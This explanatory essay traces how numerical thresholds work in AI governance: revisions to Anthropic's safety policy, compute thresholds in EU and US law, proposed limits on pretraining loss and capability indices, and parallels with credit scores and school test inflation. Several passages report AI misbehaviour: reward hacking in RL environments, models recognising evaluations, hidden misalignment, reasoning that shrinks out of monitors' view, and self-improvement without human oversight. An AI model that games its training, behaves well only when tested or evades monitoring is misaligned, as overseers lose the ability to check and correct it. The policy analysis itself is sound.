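Anthropic developed better classifiers to comply with the commitment, but eight days before the release it also narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have access to the systems that handle the weights or can request it. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from many people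 getting around a model's safeguards than from theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but an outside regulator might have asked Anthropic to make the argument sooner.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped to use thresholds to persuade others as well as to guide its own staff. It planned to add safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and to use the evidence to urge competitors and governments to act. When it published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly failed. Some models had clearly come close to thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

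In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not argue strongly that the risk was high either, because answering questions about laboratory work is only a proxy for helping someone do it. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic calls this range, where the evidence supports neither conclusion, a "zone of ambiguity". A company can adopt safeguards because of this uncertainty, but it will have more trouble convincing a competitor to adopt them for the same reason.

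The threshold for automated AI research had a further problem, because Anthropic found it hard to say what would count as crossing it. Version 2.2 had an entry-level threshold and a more advanced one, and it attached a number to the latter. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training a factor of 3, so

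yearly growth in effective compute = 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

Two years of such progress in one year would mean growth by a factor of 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. An observed or projected increase of that size would cross the threshold. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. By the same calculation, an estimate of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550, and an estimate of 4 at about 2,200.

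On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its safety policy.

| Version | What crosses the threshold for AI research |
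|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: a model can replace an entry-level researcher; a model can dramatically speed up progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, with a clarification that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
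| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation and looks likely to accelerate further |

The July version also addressed a case that the earlier wording had left open. Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress at the old pace when progress would otherwise have slowed sharply. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

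### Roadmaps, risk reports and safety cases

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the implied promise to pause, mainly because of competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to put in place. The research institute RAND has judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

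The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Maintaining ASL-3 protections is in the first group, while security strong enough to stop most state-level thieves has moved to the second. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also commits to a delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards.

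Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways round its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing its results with those of the bounties.

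The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which argues for a conclusion about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August expresses likelihoods in words. It says the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment, meaning dangerous aims that testers have missed. Four separate arguments support this claim. Taken alone, two of them support a rating of "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent of one another. But if models can recognize tests, one undetected problem could weaken more than one of the arguments. The report lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among its limitations.

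Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers see a nearly complete copy of the report and publish their comments.

OpenAI moved in the same direction with "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), which introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model passes from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case can take account of safeguards, monitoring and the setting in which people will use the model, which a capability score omits. Safety cases are also harder for outsiders to enforce than a numerical cutoff, because competent reviewers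 may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, while anyone can see that 619 is below 620.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics think Anthropic loosened a binding commitment just as the time came to meet it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The timing supports this criticism. Anthropic abandoned the sixfold margin after failing to establish it, and removed the entry-level research threshold when it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Removing that threshold also removed a commitment to explain, once a model crossed it, how the company had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level.

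Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier written a report in favour of if-then commitments, replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky admits, though, that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The 2023 policy allowed for looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the 2024 revision broadened this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had nearly always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had said that outsiders should hold the company to it.

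Karnofsky's reading of the text is correct. But a commitment gives outsiders little protection if the company can amend it before it takes effect, and many outsiders evidently did not understand this.

A stronger defence of the change is that managers have a reason to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would force their company to pause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. It might have used the footnote instead, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. They prefer an open admission to a commitment that the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

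### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 put the speed-up in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed an unredacted copy and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimates are much too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, as with the difference between credit scores of 619 and 620.

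On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner sees a good reason to count expectations, because by the time benchmark results show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement, since it has not published enough of its forecasts.

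If the pace was projected to double, version 2.2 would have required at least security that could stop state-level thieves. Version 3.4 instead calls for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and for measures that Anthropic already planned, such as central records of all important AI development work. Anthropic declared the threshold met when the consequences were fairly mild, as expected from the argument about incentives. But this is only one case, and the company might have made the same declaration under the old rules.

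Later that month the company did slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The company therefore accepted a costly delay that no rule required, and it can end the delay when it chooses.

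### Why 620 lasted and the capability numbers did not

The categories in these policies have lasted fairly well. Biological weapons and automated AI research are still central, though OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 and Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons in 2026. The procedures have also lasted and have become more detailed. California, New York and the EU now require developers of the most advanced models to publish similar frameworks.

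Anthropic's current policy has dropped most of its numbers for capability. It no longer includes the sixfold margin, the fourfold testing interval or the thousandfold increase, and applying the doubling that remains requires a judgement about its cause. Most of the exact figures left in the policy concern the company's own conduct, and people inside the company can check them by counting. For example, at least 200 employees must receive the complete risk report, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days.

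Mortgage lending moved in the opposite direction, from loose guidance to a fixed number that was hard to change because so many lenders and investors relied on it. Credit scores were also cheap, and lenders who bought the same version from the same bureau got the same score for a borrower. Anthropic was the main user of its own thresholds. It wrote them, ran most of the tests and would have borne the consequences of a pause. Porter's army engineers had to satisfy powerful opponents, but no outsider could hold Anthropic to its sixfold margin, so the company could go back to relying on judgement when the measurements proved too weak.

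Writing a capability threshold into law would make it harder for a company to change the threshold. But the law could also keep the number in force long after its meaning had shifted, as happened with the credit score cutoff of 620.

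## Numerical limits in AI law and in proposals to slow development

Legislators have mostly kept capability thresholds out of law. The main AI laws use training compute thresholds instead, and a company that exceeds one has to test, report or publish, whatever its model can do. Some proposals to slow AI development would go further and require a company that reached a numerical limit to stop and wait.

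### Counting operations

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, so

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses both quantities before training starts, and so knows by then whether the model will cross a limit. An inspector can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. Twenty thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 145 days to complete this training run. Neither calculation requires testing the model. In 2023 evaluators had few reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, but they could agree on how to count operations.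 Models trained with more compute had also generally done better on most tasks, so the count seemed informative.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

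President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶, above any model known at the time, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new model above it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

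New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The thresholds differ in how easily officials can change them. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

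### Stronger models below the threshold

If algorithms keep improving by the factor of 2.8 a year in Anthropic's safety policy, a developer could match a 2023 model that took 10²⁶ operations three years later with

10²⁶ ÷ 2.8³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than half the EU's threshold. A fixed limit on operations therefore exempts more capable models every year, much as the risk at a credit score of 620 changed while the cut-off stayed the same.

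Developers also improve models after pretraining, the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), they reward the model for good answers, for example when its code passes a test. SB 53 counts the computation used for RL, but not the computation a finished model uses to work on a problem. Many models do better when they work for longer.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and some much less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that these included models that had advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN noted a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting the later stages of training does not bring these models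 under SB 53. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. A tenfold cut offsets a little over two years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, though the lower threshold would go out of date in the same way.

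Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. This is a reasonable defense of thresholds when a harmless model crosses one, since its developer then only has to do some paperwork and testing. It works less well for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because the filter never sends them for evaluation. The EU can designate some of these models individually, if officials hear about them in time.

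The disclosure is a bigger problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. As backslashN points out, these agreements assume that nobody can train a dangerous model on the smaller clusters that inspectors do not monitor.

### What evidence would block a model

Three federal bills would let the US government block a model, which none of these thresholds does by itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December 2026.

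The bills place the burden of proof differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so officials could keep a model off the market without proving that it is dangerous. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a decision to block a model would presumably depend on the regulator's evaluations of it.

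The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the government emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

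A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that *Politico* published in October, set a harder test. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Such a trigger has some advantages, since companies cannot get around it by training more efficiently and it leaves harmless models alone however large they are. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law.

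Anthropic's experience supports the criticism, since even with full access to its models the company could not establish whether they had crossed its biological threshold. Government lawyers would rarely have better evidence before a release, so the uncertainty would usually favour the developer under this standard and the government under the MONITOR Act.

### A research measure proposed as a limit

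A government that wanted to limit the growth of AI capabilities would need a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested a measure that researchers already use: how well a model predicts text after pretraining. He published this measure for OpenAI's models and argued that companies should share it and base safety standards on it.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

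pretraining loss = average of −ln(*p*).

A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki reasons that most of what these models can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, which is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A lower loss may therefore indicate new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them. Developers can also measure loss before RL, and it saturates more slowly than a benchmark on which models already score 98 per cent.

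GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in late 2026, had a loss of 0.761. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability reaches about 50 per cent. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and he expects some of the main ways of checking models' behaviour to work less well by then. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

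Such a limit might apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the newer rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half.

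The extrapolation relies on a small amount of test text, all from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but doubtful, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess about where risk will rise, with less evidence behind it than Freddie Mac had for 620.

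### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a certain word, and each gives it a probability of 0.25. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole word is still 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the loss per token is 0.69.

Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, according to Davidmanheim. Under a single, unadjusted limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would therefore appear much closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Companies could correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

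In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the losses of the company's own models. They range from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for the best internal model in November 2026, on a different scale from OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### Similar loss, different capability

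Loss measured after pretraining does not measure anything the model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
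|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had losses of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

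These examples come from a period when RL produced most of the progress. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. Loss has been a better guide to Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 lists the loss and score of seven of them from 2026, from Fable 5, with 0.250 and 169.9, to the November internal model, with 0.225 and 186.3. Ranking the seven by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that two neighbouring models change places. Loss seems to rank models reasonably well while a company's later training stays much the same. A limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to change that training.

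### A cheap number to make worse

Borrowers want a high credit score, but developers under a limit on loss would want their models to look bad at predicting text. Kaplan argues that they could achieve this while giving up almost nothing. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model's predictions. They could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has learned. The measured loss would be higher, but the model might be just as capable after RL. This wouldn't require deliberate cheating, because engineers choosing between two equally good methods could pick the one with the higher loss.

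Customers never see a model's loss, but, as Kaplan points out, they would notice a fall in the abilities that a capability index measures. A company that wanted a lower index score would therefore have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. This is a good reason to prefer the index for products already on sale, but a weaker one for internal models, which have no customers and are the most likely to speed up AI research.

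### More reinforcement learning instead

If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into RL. Anthropic warns that they could also use the time to find better training methods (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan thinks smaller pretrained models with very intensive RL could be more dangerous than larger ones with less RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If one accidentally rewards cheating, more intensive training makes the model cheat more.

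Kaplan's evidence is a set of automated tests for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger pretrained models behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well because it recognized the tests. The comparison also varies model size, not the amount of RL, so it only indirectly supports a claim about what more RL would do.

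There is also evidence on the other side. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has published an experiment that directly compares the two risks.

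Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since a carelessly set common limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic before it restricted OpenAI. That interest does not affect the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, which uses OpenAI's own losses. The comparison also does not refute all of Pachocki's proposal, which mentions "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

### Capability indices as limits

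Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would cover the gains from RL, but a limit based on it would have other problems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's scale and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. A limit of 165 would stop Astra and allow Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. That skill is probably more relevant to automating AI research than Astra's lead in mathematics.

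A rule would also have to specify whose version of the index it uses. Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's version, more than ten points higher than on Epoch AI's, much as a borrower can have different scores from FICO and VantageScore. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Scores on the same version are therefore not strictly comparable either.

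*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a capability index to adjust other limits. Under one option, a company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The government would tighten or loosen these requirements as capabilities changed, so an error of a few points in the index would alter a percentage rather than decide whether a company had to stop development.

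A company's total research compute is harder to shrink through efficiency than the compute in one training run, because experiments and RL also use a great deal of compute. But companies could label capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Even with a definition, someone has to check the companies' logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) judge that basic logging by the companies would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

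For the long term, Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, which could not exceed a maximum such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This limit is much closer to what the rules are meant to control than a limit on loss or compute. A constant monthly risk of 1 per cent compounds to about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), so the limit is less strict than it may sound. The assessors' estimates would also be subjective, which Lifland and colleagues admit makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

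### Waiting periods

A limit can also be a number of days. The five principles that Amodei has proposed for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human oversight. As Faisal describes the proposal, companies that train a new internal model that advances the state of the art would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, so that evaluators have time to examine it. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer delay of perhaps nine months.

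Suppose that each generation of models is needed to build the next, and that this takes *T* days. A waiting period of *W* days lengthens the cycle to *T* + *W*. If *T* is 180 and *W* is 30, development takes 17 per cent longer. If automation later cuts *T* to 30, the same wait doubles the cycle. The delay therefore has the most effect when AI research is moving fastest, without anyone having to measure its speed. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

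Days are easier to count than capabilities, but the rule still requires someone to decide which models advance the state of the art and which uses count as AI research. Companies also train some models in stages and keep improving them after they are in use. If the waiting period began when a company declared a model finished, it could do so early, continue training during the wait, and start using a stronger model on the day the period ended.

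## School tests: what happened to scores when penalties depended on them

Nobody yet knows how AI companies would behave under a limit on pretraining loss or a capability index, because no such limit is in force. But American schools have worked under numerical targets for decades. Researchers have compared pupils' scores on the tests that determined penalties with their scores on other tests, which gives a rough measure of how much of the improvement in scores was real.

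Tests had a reputation for fairness before schools depended on them. In 1883 Congress introduced competitive examinations for some federal jobs, which politicians had been handing out to their supporters. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to test its recruits, and it tested about 1.7 million men. Clerks could mark the papers quickly and rank everyone on one scale. Yerkes believed that the tests measured inborn intelligence, but for one question recruits had to say whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. It was a cooking fat, which an intelligent recruit who had just arrived from Sicily might not have known.

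Carl Brigham, who had worked on the army tests, adapted them into the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) for college admissions. About 8,000 applicants took the first SAT in 1926. In the 1930s, Harvard began using it to find scholarship students outside the private schools that usually supplied its undergraduates. Like the cost-benefit ratios of Porter's engineers, a score was easier to defend than an interviewer's impression of who would fit in. Many universities have since stopped requiring the SAT, and some of them have reinstated the requirement.

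### Tests in court

Once tests could keep people out of jobs and ordinary classrooms, judges had to decide whether the scores justified the decisions. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly confined its black workers to the lowest-paid department of one plant. In July 1965, on the day a federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring workers to pass two commercial aptitude tests to enter the better-paid departments. The pass marks were close to the median for high-school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

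In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which had never studied whether its tests predicted job performance. White employees hired before the new requirements were doing the work well. After *Griggs*, an employer whose test excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants had to show that the test was related to the job, even if nobody had intended to discriminate.

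*Larry P. v. Riles* raised a similar question about schools. California used IQ tests to place children it considered mentally retarded in separate classes, where they learned little that would help them return to regular ones. Black children made up about a tenth of the state's pupils but a quarter of those in the separate classes. In 1979 a federal judge found that nobody had validated the tests for placing black children in these classes, and barred the state from using them for that purpose. A year later a judge in Chicago read through the questions in largely the same tests, found only a handful biased, and let the schools keep using them.

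Both disputes were about construct validity, and both judges could treat the scores as fixed facts about the children. That became harder when states began judging schools by their pupils' scores, because schools could do a great deal to change those scores.

### A familiar test returns

In the late 1980s a family doctor, John Cannell, asked state education departments how their pupils were doing and learned that almost every state considered itself above the national average. The explanation was partly innocent: test publishers set the average by testing a national sample, and schools kept comparing themselves with that sample for years while scores rose everywhere. Teachers had also grown familiar with the tests.

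In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) tried to separate familiarity with a test from learning. They studied third-graders in a large, poor city district that published each school's results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The scores are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the score of an average pupil in the third month of fourth grade.

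| Year | Test | Score of the median school in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, given again by the researchers | 3.8 |

When the test changed, the public saw scores fall and then recover. Some of the fall occurred because Test B compared pupils with a more recent, higher-scoring national sample. But the recovery did not appear on Test C, where pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower than pupils in 1986. Among about 750 pupils who took both tests in 1990, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile in mathematics on Test B and the 51st on Test C, after an adjustment for the age of the national samples. One school scored more than three years lower on Test C, which it was no longer preparing for, than on Test B.

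To check whether pupils had tried less hard on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. This version didn't count either, yet its scores differed from the official results by no more than a month. The pupils also hadn't changed much since 1986, as the average minority share of enrolment in the schools was almost the same. The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test C had again fallen by about four months since 1986, but the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C in 1990.

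Richard Phelps, a defender of standardized testing, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for inflated scores is thin, and that the district and tests in this study are unidentified. So nobody can repeat the study. The researchers had promised confidentiality because the results could embarrass the district, and another district withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared being recognized. The comparison of the same pupils on two tests is still strong evidence about mathematics in that district, but we can't tell from one district how common the problem was.

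### Texas and the national test

Score inflation is a rise in scores larger than the rise in what pupils know. Researchers estimate it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that carries no stakes:

score inflation ≈ gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test.

The two tests usually have different scales, so researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average.

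Texas pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluation of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. TAAS scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a Texas miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that many researchers consider the best available check on state results.

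NAEP is hard to coach for. Outsiders choose a sample of schools, and trained administrators give the test instead of the class teacher. Each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could finish, and it mixes multiple-choice, short-answer and essay questions. A teacher who drilled a class in a few kinds of question would gain little. More importantly, the teacher would have no reason to, because NAEP gives no results for individual pupils or schools. Like the census in Campbell's Chicago, it owes much of its reliability to how little depends on it. If a state paid bonuses for NAEP results, schools would start to prepare for NAEP too.

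Between 1994 and 1998 the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, so

score inflation ≈ 0.31 − 0.13 = 0.18 standard deviations,

or more than half of the reported gain. A pupil who started at the 50th percentile would reach about the 62nd with a gain of 0.31, but only the 55th with a gain of 0.13. For one minority group the gain on the state test was as high as 0.49, while black and Hispanic pupils together gained 0.15 on NAEP.

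Texas officials took the larger minority gains on the state test as proof that the state was closing the gap between the races, but on NAEP the gap widened slightly. By 1998 the average white fourth-grader was a full standard deviation ahead of the average black fourth-grader in NAEP reading, about twice the difference on the state test. Klein and colleagues did not establish why, but they thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils, which were under the most pressure, had spent the most time on test preparation. Texas published the questions after each test and wrote similar ones the next year, so old papers were good practice. Some of the narrowing on the state test may also have occurred because the test was easy and the best pupils could not score any higher.

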